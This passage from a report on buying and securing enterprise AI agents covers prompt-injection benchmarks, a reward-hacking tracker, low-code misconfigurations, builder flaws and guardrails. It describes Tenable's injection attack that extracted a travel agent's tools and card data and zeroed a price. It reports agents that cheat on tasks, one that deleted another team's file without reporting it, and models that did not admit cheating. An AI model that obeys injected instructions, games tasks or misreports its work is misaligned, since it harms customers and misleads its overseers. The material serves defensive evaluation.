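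Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes collaborated on the replacement benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work in many settings. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 tries. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on the external benchmark.

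*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts on the Sol version, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The 2025 contest showed the same gap between direct and indirect attacks. OpenAI ran these tests itself with its own attacks, so the results are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-5.6 against Opus 5.

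After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. All the contests mentioned so far tested models in mock workplaces. In the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers wrote the earlier part of each conversation in advance, and the model had a single turn to resist the attack. The contests are therefore good evidence about the weakness that vendors' agents share, but poor evidence about any one vendor's product. In November 2026, Gray Swan was running a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in production, which comes closer to the evidence a buyer needs.

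### How the counting changes the answer

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, at 0.5%. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks, a single attempt against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and with 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A vendor whose agent used this model could truthfully have quoted any of these four figures.

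A buyer cannot work out the later figures from the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts, not far from the measured 33.6%, but 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured 63%. The attempts therefore were not independent with equal odds of success. Most likely, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. A buyer needs to know which group its own use belongs to and cannot tell from an average.

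Reflection's report keeps the two ways of counting apart. Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual prompt injections rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Attackers who can send a message again at no cost should worry a buyer more than the first result suggests. (Shade had trained against Claude models, so its results for other models are hard to compare.)

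Even when no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in the company's own software, a result The Decoder called a big deal. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 2.3% for 129 attempts and 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for 6,000.

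The rule assumes that future attacks will be like the ones in the test, but attackers have good reason to try something else. Willison (2026) argued for this reason that 6,000 failed attempts gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He agreed that training had made injection much harder, but still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

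A test's result can depend on how the testers define success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attack runs against a whole agent, scored by two different judges. The judges nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in another 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. A vendor who counts only complete successes would leave out the partial ones, though a partly successful attack might already have opened a confidential file.

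### A tracker for cheating

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Most of the attention went to a benchmark for reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

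The cheating rate is useful to a company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised, but a low rate does not mean the model resists prompt injection, because a model might do its own tasks honestly and still follow an attacker's instructions. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and some of the others involve attackers, so a buyer should check which one a vendor is quoting.

Buyers also cannot find cheating just by asking the agent. In experiments by UK AISI, models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but their accounts were unreliable either way.

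Much of the public evidence on attacks and cheating comes from Gray Swan. It ran the contests, helped build the benchmark that Anthropic quotes, tested Beam for Reflection and now publishes the tracker. It also sells testing and monitoring products, and its *Latest News* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and a company that sells tests has a reputation to protect. But Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes its work hard for outsiders to check. A second evaluator with different customers would make the results more convincing.

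### Ten platforms at one bank

Few public tests cover the finished platforms that a business compares when it buys, each with its own connectors, memory and administration tools. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes one global bank's attempt to compare such platforms directly. The bank's innovation laboratory assessed ten, including products from Google, Microsoft, UiPath and H2O.ai.

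Vendors demonstrated their platforms on three kinds of work: credit-risk analysis, answering questions from documents, and process automation. A panel of technical and business staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, such as memory, planning, tool use and ease of use. The laboratory added up the average scores for each quality, for a maximum of 90. Five platforms scored between 61.7 and 69.2, and the other five between 32.0 and 43.0. Changing the weights of the qualities did not move any platform between the two groups.

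The result looked clear, but Ali and colleagues then examined how the nine qualities varied together. They used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether several scores rise and fall as one:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of qualities, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the platforms' marks on quality $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their totals. If the marks on different qualities were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the separate variances, and $\alpha$ would be 0. In the bank's results, the nine variances add up to about 26 and the variance of the totals is about 198, so $\alpha = \tfrac{9}{8}(1 - 26/198) \approx 0.98$, close to the maximum of 1.

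Such a high alpha is suspicious here because a platform with a good memory has no particular reason to support open standards well too. It would be welcome in an exam where every question tests the same skill. Ali and colleagues think the most likely cause is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. They conclude that the panel measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

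It is also possible that strong companies build products that are good in every respect, and ten platforms are too few to rule this out. But the way the bank ran the exercise makes a halo effect plausible. The panel watched presentations that the laboratory had helped the vendors prepare, and the vendors supplied the figures on speed and cost. Only the ratings for ease of use were partly independent of the others, which suggests that raters could separate the qualities at least sometimes. The laboratory did not keep individual marks, so nobody can check how closely the raters agreed.

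The larger problem for security is that the study included no adversarial testing. The bank ranked ten platforms without testing whether a malicious document could hijack any of them, even though banks are among the most cautious buyers of software.

Ali and colleagues recommend that the buyer run the tasks instead of the vendor, on systems the buyer controls and with fixed task definitions. Raters would then score traces and other records instead of a presentation. Some requirements, including correct authorisation, complete audit traces and resistance to injection, would be pass or fail. No score for planning or memory could make up for failing one of them. The bank has not yet tried this part of the scheme.

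The proposal is sound, mainly because a vendor cannot prepare for a task it has never seen. A buyer could hide an instruction in one of its own test invoices and see whether the agent changes the bank details. It would have to repeat the test, because results vary between runs. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 independent runs. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 84%, by the statistical interval that Ali and colleagues recommend. Large companies can afford this work, but a firm with no security staff will probably have to rely on a test that someone else has paid for.

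### Why results expire, and what a contract can repair

A test result applies only to the version tested. Vendors can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool without the customer doing anything. In Reflection's test without the added policy, the attack worked against DeepSeek V4 Flash in 17.9% of runs and never against V4.1 Flash. The newer model resisted this attack better, but buyers have no guarantee that an update will improve security. Even if the new model is safer, a new tool for sending messages can give an attacker a way to get data out. Customers may also not notice that the model has changed. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, selects its OpenAI model automatically.

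Test results also go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing, because a year-old test gives little evidence of how an agent handles attacks invented since. Dziemian and colleagues point to newer attacks that adapt to a defence and have beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

Ali and colleagues recommend recording the exact version tested and repeating the tests when it changes. A buyer can write this into the contract by requiring notice before the vendor changes the model, adds a tool, widens the permissions or passes data to a new supplier. Ideally, the contract would also let the buyer leave a new tool switched off. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the notice period so that buyers don't wait 30 days for a patch.

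The contract should require a new outside test after any major change, and at least once a year even without one. The buyer should ask for the full report, including the number of attempts per scenario and the attacks that worked. It should also ask for permission to run its own attacks in a separate account with invented data, because attacking a vendor's live service without permission could break the contract or the law.

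How soon customers learn of an incident depends on what triggers the vendor's duty to report it. Context.ai, for example, took a month to learn that its intruder had probably stolen tokens. A clause that requires notice only once the vendor has confirmed harm to customers would have allowed that month to pass without notice. It is better to require notice of any intrusion into systems that hold customers' tokens or data, even if some warnings turn out to be false alarms. Customers can then cancel their tokens while the vendor is still investigating.

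Log access lets a customer check some things without waiting for the vendor. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action records for only 10 of the 30 agents, while 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The contract should give the customer full traces that it can export and keep, so that it can score its own tests and keep auditing the agent after the purchase.

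There is little evidence on how much such terms reduce harm. A vendor's promise does not bind its suppliers unless it passes the same terms on to them, and compensation does not bring back stolen records. Large vendors also tend to offer small customers standard, non-negotiable terms.

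## How low-code agents come to be misconfigured

A contract can require a vendor to test its agent, but it doesn't control what an organisation's own staff do in a low-code tool. Even when the platform's code works correctly, an agent built on it can give customer records to strangers because its maker chose the wrong menu option. Many people now make these choices. Microsoft (2026) reported that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with its low-code tools in November 2025.

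In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations they said they kept seeing in Copilot Studio agents. Each entry includes a search query that finds the problem and a setting or practice that reduces it. Microsoft makes Copilot Studio and also sells Microsoft Defender, the security product in which the queries run. The researchers call the ten mistakes common but give no figures for any of them. Still, the descriptions are detailed enough to follow an agent from its creation until everyone has forgotten it.

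Most preventive settings apply to an environment, a container for agents and apps with its own rules. An administrator can set strict rules in the environment where staff publish agents and looser ones where they experiment. The most versatile rule is the data policy, which controls what the agents in an environment may connect to and how makers may publish them.

### Missing instructions

A maker normally starts by describing the agent's job in plain language. In Copilot Studio's generative orchestration mode, the model selects tools during each run. If the maker writes no instructions, the model has little to guide it beyond the user's request and the tool descriptions. Microsoft warns that such an agent may drift from its purpose, trigger unplanned actions, and be more vulnerable to hostile prompts.

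The warning is plausible, given how much one short policy helped in Reflection's test, but a maker who isn't a programmer is unlikely to think of writing one.

Microsoft doesn't name a setting that stops a maker from publishing an agent without instructions. Administrators can advise makers through the welcome message, search for agents that have no instructions, and rely on filters that check agents while they run.

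### Maker credentials and stored secrets

Next, the maker connects the agent to company systems. Each tool needs an account to sign in with. Microsoft lets the maker choose between the user's account and the maker's own, an option known as maker credentials.

Suppose a personnel manager builds an agent to answer questions about holiday entitlement. The agent has a tool that reads the personnel database, which also contains salaries. The manager signs in to the database once, chooses maker credentials and shares the agent with the whole company. An employee who has no access to the database then asks the agent what a colleague earns. The model requests a database search, and the platform runs it with the manager's credentials. The database confirms that the manager may see salaries and returns the figure, which the agent passes to the employee.

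The attacker in this example, if there is one, only asked a question. Nobody stole a password. The database correctly enforced its rules for the account used to query it, but it could not detect that someone else was making the request.

Set notation makes the size of the exposure clear. Let $T$ be all the data that the agent's tools can fetch, $P_u$ the data that the user may open, and $P_m$ the data that the maker may open. With the user's own credentials, the user can get at most $T \cap P_u$, the data that belongs to both sets. With maker credentials, the limit is $T \cap P_m$. The data newly exposed to this user is therefore

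$$(T \cap P_m) \setminus P_u,$$

which is everything the tools can fetch with the maker's rights, minus what the user could already open. The manager could shrink it by giving the agent a tool that reads only the holiday table, or by connecting through an account with few permissions. Sharing the agent only with people who may already see salaries would also work, though it would defeat the purpose of the agent.

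Makers often have an understandable reason for choosing their own credentials. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, which companies use to track IT requests. Duffy had read-only access and thought that was enough for the agent. Microsoft's support staff suggested a fix that did not work, but switching the tool to maker credentials did, as a co-worker had already discovered. This may have been safe, depending on what the ServiceNow records contained. An older Microsoft help page, *Configuring end user authentication*, describes the option as acceptable for low-risk uses, such as looking up a support team's phone number.

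An administrator can remove the option for a whole environment. Each user then has to sign in to the connected service, and the agent can fetch only what that user's account allows. The change applies immediately to existing agents as well as new ones, so users who never had to sign in before get a prompt.

The larger drawback is that agents without a user stop working. When an agent starts on a schedule or in response to an email, nobody is present to sign in, and Microsoft warns that the agent's tool calls will fail. A company that wants such agents therefore needs at least one environment where the block is off. Keeping that environment separate and letting only a few people build in it would be sensible.

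Some makers also paste a password or an API key into the agent while testing it, and leave it there. Anyone who can read the agent's definition can copy the key, which works until someone replaces it. Microsoft advises makers to store secrets in Azure Key Vault, its secret-storage service, so that the agent fetches the key only when it runs. Administrators can also require a review before an agent moves from development to production, so that a reviewer can spot a key the maker forgot to remove.

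### Web requests, email and MCP tools

An agent with too much access does more damage if it can also send data out. Copilot Studio offers ready-made connectors to many services, but a maker can instead have the agent send a web request to any address, which skips the connectors' built-in identity checks and limits. Microsoft's researchers look for requests that are unencrypted, use unusual ports, or go to a service that already has a connector. Makers often copy such requests from an example or use them for a quick test.

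Email is dangerous mainly when the model chooses the recipient, because a hidden instruction in a document can then make the agent send internal data to an attacker. If the maker fixes the recipient in advance, the same instruction can do much less harm. Microsoft also flags agents that makers deliberately set up to email outside addresses. Many have a legitimate purpose, such as confirming a customer's order, but somebody should check what they send.

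MCP tools create risk when makers copy them from one agent to another or leave them connected when they are no longer needed. Microsoft's query for this entry lists every agent with an MCP tool, including those that makers set up carefully, so a company needs to review the results and shouldn't report the total as a count of mistakes.

Data policies cover all of these routes. Microsoft lets administrators block web requests, individual connectors and the events that start an agent. Administrators can also sort connectors into groups, and an agent cannot pass data between connectors in different groups. If the customer database were in one group and an outside email service in another, no agent in that environment could mail out customer records, even if its maker intended it to or an attacker instructed it to. For agents that must send email, Microsoft suggests allowing only certain actions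 or having a person approve each message.

### Sharing and sign-in

Once the agent works, its maker shares it. Sharing it with the whole company is easier than working out who needs it, but doing so lets people with unrelated jobs trigger actions they don't understand. It also lets an intruder who has taken over a junior employee's account use the agent.

Administrators can set sharing limits in what Microsoft calls a Managed Environment. They can stop makers from sharing agents with security groups, which may contain thousands of people, and cap the number of individual viewers, who can use an agent but not change it. Neither limit restricts sharing with individual editors, who can change the agent, so a company that relies on these limits should check who has editing rights.

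A maker can also turn off sign-in. Microsoft turns it on by default for new agents, but selecting "No authentication" opens the agent to anyone with the link. A maker may do this to get past an error rather than to make the agent public. *Protect Your Copilots*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes one who got an error message when choosing Microsoft's sign-in and picked "No authentication" because it worked.

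This mistake makes maker credentials far more dangerous. A stranger normally has no right to any of the company's data, so $P_u$ is empty and the exposed data is all of $T \cap P_m$. Anyone who finds the link to an agent with both settings gets the maker's access to every connected tool.

A data policy can stop makers from publishing agents that don't require sign-in. Microsoft is also introducing a separate control over which sign-in methods makers may choose. Administrators should test their rules, because a Microsoft support article describes users who could still publish agents that didn't require sign-in, despite attempts to prevent it.

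### Dormant and ownerless agents

Low-code agents accumulate because they are easy to make and nobody has to delete them. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft systems, says its customers with at least 5,000 users typically have a few dozen Copilot Studio agents at launch, two or three hundred after six months and more than a thousand after a year. Rencore has a commercial interest in the problem, but even half as many agents would be more than a small IT team could review by hand.

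A published agent can still respond to requests after months without use, and its connections may carry permissions that were reasonable for a project that has since ended. Microsoft's queries classify an agent as dormant after 30 days without use. This is only a rough guide, since a company might need its agent for tax forms just once a year.

The problem is worse when the maker leaves the company. The agent may keep running after IT has disabled the maker's account, with nobody responsible for updating it or noticing when it starts to give wrong answers. Microsoft lists dormant and ownerless agents separately, but one agent can easily be both.

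No setting prevents agents from being neglected. Administrators can find candidates for removal in the Power Platform inventory, which lists all agents with their owners and recent activity, but only if someone is assigned to review it. They can then quarantine an agent while they ask whether anyone needs it. This is safer than deleting it immediately, because a team such as payroll may use it only once a quarter.

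### The help-desk agent

Microsoft illustrates its list with a hypothetical example. Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information. The maker then decides the agent doesn't need authentication because it is "only" for internal use. The security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

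Microsoft concludes that this agent has "more than half of the risks" on the list, which would mean at least six. It doesn't identify them, and the description supports fewer than six.

| Misconfiguration | Does the description support it? |
|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Probably; the maker shares it internally, but Microsoft does not say how widely |
| No sign-in | Yes |
| Risky web requests | No mention |
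| Email that could leak data | No mention |
| Dormant agent or connection | No; the agent is new |
| Maker credentials | Probably; without sign-in, the agent has no user's account to open the database with |
| Hard-coded secrets | No mention |
| MCP tool | Yes |
| Missing instructions | Doubtful; it has "simple" instructions, which may be incomplete |
| No active owner | No; the maker still works there |

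Two of the ten misconfigurations are certain and two more are likely. The thin instructions make five, so Microsoft must have assumed something it left out of the story. The combination matters more than the exact count, because an agent that requires no sign-in and connects to customer records is a serious exposure even if its maker did everything else correctly.

Requiring sign-in would keep strangers out, but any employee who could use the agent could still read customer records through the maker's account. Requiring each user's own credentials would prevent that too, since staff without access to the database couldn't reach it through the agent. The support team might then find that half its members can't use the agent and have to ask the database's owner for access, which would prompt the review that the maker skipped.

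### How common the mistakes are

Independent counts exist for only part of the list. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* reports that researchers at Zenity, an agent-security company, found thousands of public Copilot Studio agents on the internet in one year and later developed a method that located tens of thousands of existing agents. One agent contained a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company.

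Two Zenity researchers found tens of thousands of agents across several platforms, thousands of which needed no authentication, according to a third-party summary of their conference talk (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026, *Total Recon*). Many of the others may have required sign-in, so that outsiders could find them but not use them. Some of the agents without authentication were presumably public on purpose, such as one that answers questions on a shop's website. Zenity Labs cautions that a public agent is not necessarily a vulnerability.

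These counts show that open agents are not rare, but the rate is unknown because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many Copilot Studio agents exist. The counts also don't cover maker credentials, which an outsider can't easily see. Microsoft could settle both questions by publishing how many agents each of its ten queries finds.

The closest figure to a misconfiguration rate comes from a different kind of product. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and found leaked or exposed credentials in 520 of them (3.1%). Developers wrote and published those skills for others to use, so the rate may be higher or lower for agents that office staff build for their colleagues.

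### Defaults, and who is to blame

Microsoft's statements about its defaults are hard to reconcile. In its February list, Microsoft says that sign-in is on by default, but also blames open agents partly on makers who left authentication "in its default state". It also says that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but a few lines earlier it says that maker authentication is the default for "certain tools", which it doesn't name.

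The age of some agents may be part of the explanation. According to Zenity Labs, Copilot Studio agents were public by default until Microsoft changed this after Zenity criticised it in a 2024 conference talk, so an agent from before the change could still have the old setting. The statements about credentials may also differ because some describe the default and others the available options. A new tool can start with the user's credentials selected while the maker can still switch, and Microsoft's documentation confirms that both options are available unless an administrator removes one.

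Administrators seem to have waited a long time for the power to block maker credentials. Microsoft first scheduled the block for 19 September 2025, according to HandsOnTek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*. A later notice gave 30 October 2025, and another gave 25 August 2026; the IT company itelio republished both. If the last date is right, the general release came six months after Microsoft's researchers advised customers to restrict maker credentials. In all three notices, the block is off by default.

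The argument for blaming makers is that they deliberately continue after a warning. Copilot Studio's automatic security scan alerts makers who turn off sign-in or switch to maker credentials. The study of agent skills similarly attributes 84% of its cases to developer negligence.

Developers are only partly to blame for that figure. In most of the faulty skills, the developer had left in a line of testing code that printed a password or key. This is careless in any program, but usually only someone with access to the program's output would see what was printed. Agent frameworks make the mistake much worse because they feed printed output back to the model, so a user may be able to get the key by asking for it.

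People can also expose secrets while following the rules. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on public hosting platforms, flagged 936 that had followed the official guidance on handling secrets but may have leaked them through public logs. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many leaks. These applications were not low-code agents, but their developers knew more about software than most makers of low-code agents do.

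Copilot Studio has other permissive defaults. Its simpler version, Copilot Studio lite, lets all users share agents with the entire organisation unless an administrator restricts sharing, according to itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*. Connected Agents, which lets one agent use another's abilities, was also on by default when eSecurity Planet published *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, which reported that administrators could see little of what passed between agents.

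Product design is more to blame than makers are, mainly because makers are the least able to judge the risk. A warning does little for someone like Duffy, who saw letting colleagues view data through Duffy's account as the solution. A vendor can also fix a bad default once for every new agent, as Microsoft did with sign-in, while a company would have to train thousands of makers and then their replacements.

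But if Microsoft blocked maker credentials everywhere now, it would break every scheduled agent that depends on them. A reasonable compromise would be to block them by default in new environments and let administrators make exceptions. Administrators are also partly responsible, since most of the settings described here already exist and they have to turn them on.

### Flaws in Langflow, n8n and Flowise

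Some low-code builders are programs that a company installs on its own server. People who build agents with them can make all the mistakes above, but the company also has to install patches for flaws in the builder's code, and attackers look for companies that haven't.

Before 2026, the security company VulnCheck knew of one flaw that attackers had exploited in Langflow, an open-source agent builder now owned by IBM. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, reported in August 2026 that the number had risen to twelve. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws on deliberately vulnerable servers that it runs as decoys. This figure indicates attackers' interest rather than the number of victims. VulnCheck could also see hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still vulnerable.

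The decoys also showed what attackers wanted. One intruder installed software to collect credentials and control the server remotely. Another used the server to mine cryptocurrency, turned off its audit log and began searching for more targets. At the end of August, attackers started using a thirteenth flaw. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports that they looked for keys to OpenAI and Amazon accounts, Langflow's own secret key and access to other machines. Like Drift's token store, a builder is valuable to a thief because it holds keys to other systems, although usually those of only one organisation.

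Repair times varied widely. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that researchers disclosed the thirteenth flaw to the vendor in July 2025 and that it became public, still unpatched, in January 2026, more than seven months before the attacks. The security company Tenable reported another flaw in January 2026 and waited six months for an acknowledgement and a fix, according to The Stack. Customers sometimes had very little time to respond. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers within about 20 hours of an advisory on 17 March.

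In July, IBM (2026) disclosed that Langflow contained hard-coded credentials, one of the mistakes on Microsoft's list for makers. IBM rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, and the only fix it offered was a new version. Companies were exposed until they updated, even if their makers had stored every secret correctly.

IBM announced two more critical flaws in Langflow on 28 October, which could let someone without an account get past the login or run code on the server. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) explains that only version 1.13.0 fixes them. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still has both flaws, so a cautious administrator who chose the smaller update remained exposed. Neither flaw was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities at the end of October, though six earlier Langflow flaws were.

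Langflow's defaults added to the danger. Up to version 1.12.8, automatic login was on by default and gave every visitor full control without a password. A note in Langflow's code warned that the setting was only for development, and version 1.13 turned it off. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warned about the August flaw, which could also give a stranger control of a server with default settings. An administrator who keeps an unsafe default has misconfigured the server only in the sense of not changing the setting it came with.

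Attackers have also exploited n8n, an office automation tool that many people use to build agents. One flaw let anyone with an account run code on the server. n8n fixed it in December 2025, and the US government added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026, as NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* records. In an advisory reproduced in MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613*, n8n suggested that customers who couldn't update immediately let only fully trusted users create or edit workflows. This is sound advice, but it removes the main reason for having a low-code tool, which is to let a wide range of people build workflows.

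Attackers could exploit another n8n flaw only if a maker had built a certain kind of web form that accepted uploads. The flaw let them read files on the server without an account. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) dates the fix to 18 November 2025 and the advisory to 7 January 2026. Working attack code appeared on the same day as the advisory, so customers who waited for a warning had no time to update before the code was out, even though the fix had been available for seven weeks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* advised anyone who couldn't update to restrict public forms or take the server offline.

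Flowise, another open-source agent builder, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers were reachable from the public internet when VulnCheck first saw an attacker use the flaw. Some of them may not have been running a vulnerable version, but many probably had no need to be publicly reachable. A company that keeps its builder on a private network is much harder to attack in the hours between an advisory and an update.

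## How guardrails work in low-code tools and where they fail

Settings such as data policies and sharing limits take effect before anyone uses an agent. While the agent runs, a low-code tool can check each request at several more points. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's booking agent to move a trip by a week and, in the same sentence, tells it to set the price to zero. The company wants the agent to change only the date.

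### Five layers

| Layer | What it sees | What it can block | Who switches it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Everything the model reads | Nothing by force; the model may decline | Maker |
| Input classifier | The text that the tool passes to it | A message, before the model acts on it | The platform in some tools, the maker in others |
| Check on each tool call | The proposed call, and often the conversation behind it | The call, before it runs | Usually an administrator |
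| Output filter | The finished reply | The reply, but not actions the agent has already taken | Usually the maker |
| Human approval | The tool's name and the values the model chose | The call, before it runs | Usually the maker |

Written instructions work only if the model follows them, so they are not guardrails in the strict sense. If the maker writes that the agent must never change a price, the model receives that sentence together with the customer's message, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

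An input classifier is separate software, often a second language model, that estimates whether a text is an attack. Microsoft builds one into Copilot Studio and says its protection against indirect prompt injection works without any setup. In n8n, the maker has to add the check as a step, connect a model to it and choose which text it reads, according to n8n's *Guardrails*. If the maker chooses only the customer's message, the check will miss an instruction hidden in a hotel's web page that the agent opens later. The maker also sets a threshold for how confident the classifier must be before it flags a message. n8n calls a higher threshold "stricter", but it flags fewer messages, so a maker who wants more protection could easily raise the threshold when they should lower it.

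The next check happens when the model proposes a tool call, such as an update to the booking record. Microsoft's Defender product can allow or block each call in Copilot Studio before it runs (Microsoft, 2026). Customers can also connect another company's checking service or write their own. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio sends the service the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, the identities of the user and the agent, the proposed tool and its inputs, and the model's reason for choosing it. The travel company could write a service with a fixed rule that blocks any call that changes a price. But the security company Pangea notes that the service can only allow or block a whole call, so if the model put the new date and the new price into one update, the rule would block the date change too.

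The checking service has one second to answer. In February 2026, when the feature was still in preview, the tool ran by default if the service was broken or too slow, unless an administrator had chosen to block the request. Administrators of two Microsoft products must work together to set up the Defender version. If they leave out one of the connections, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but shows no alerts about them in its portal.

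An output filter checks the agent's reply before the customer sees it. In n8n, it can look for card numbers, passwords and links to sites that the maker has not approved, and replace them with placeholders. It cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as changing a price. Links should be checked separately because Pluto Security, a vendor, found that Copilot Studio could display links from outside content as clickable, which makes a phishing link seem to come from the agent.

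Human approval pauses a tool call until someone accepts or rejects it. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how a maker can require approval for selected tools and send the request to someone other than the person chatting with the agent. A separate approver matters in the travel example because the customer would approve a free trip. Creatio, another low-code vendor, sends requests to a delegate by default, but makers can have the user confirm instead.

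Most of these layers do nothing until somebody adds them, and Staufer and colleagues found that agent builders commonly leave guardrails optional. Some layers also need a second setting. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Security for Low-Code/No-Code Platforms* describes an add-on that detects attacks with both a model and fixed patterns, but the patterns stay off unless the customer also specifies which agent framework it uses. An administrator who turned on only the main setting could reasonably believe that both detection methods were working.

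### Why instructions alone are weak

The security company Tenable built almost exactly this travel agent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that could create, read and update bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's document and list store. The researchers filled the store with invented customers and card numbers and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

At first the agent refused to reveal what tools it had. When the researchers reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, the agent listed all its tools. They then asked for several bookings by number and received other customers' card details. They also had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

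Both the instructions and the permissions failed. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking, but the agent ran it several times. The tool for editing a booking could also edit the price, so SharePoint accepted the new price as an ordinary update. A maker who tested each tool once, with an honest request, would have noticed neither problem.

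This was a single demonstration by Tenable, which sells agent security, and it does not establish a failure rate. Microsoft's built-in classifier was presumably running, since Copilot Studio agents have it by default, but Tenable does not mention it.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long instructions can keep a model from revealing secrets to a persistent attacker. They gave a model three secrets, and an automated attacker sent it ten messages per round, rewriting them based on the replies. With rules such as "NEVER reveal credentials" in its instructions, the model revealed its secrets in round 49, after almost 500 messages. Repeating the rules at the start and end of the instructions delayed this until round 277.

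Input screening did no better in that test. A combination of fixed patterns and a classifier failed in round 39, sooner than the plain rules, though a ten-round difference between single campaigns means little. Instructions are still the weaker layer in practice, because their failure leaves no sign. A classifier that blocks 38 rounds of attacks produces hundreds of alerts that somebody could act on before it fails, while a model that refuses 48 rounds of requests and then complies may leave only a long chat in the tool's records.

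Instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort to write, and one short policy stopped most of the attacks in Reflection's test. They can stop a careless attacker but shouldn't be the only protection for anything valuable.

### The arithmetic of a classifier

A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of honest messages sounds accurate. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. (These figures are illustrative.) The classifier flags 9.5 attacks on average, and about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest messages. The share of alerts that are real is

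$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{1009.4} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. Better detection would hardly help, since even a classifier that caught all 10 attacks would still have only 1% real alerts. The false alarms dominate because honest messages outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed a day |
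|---|---|---|---|---|---|
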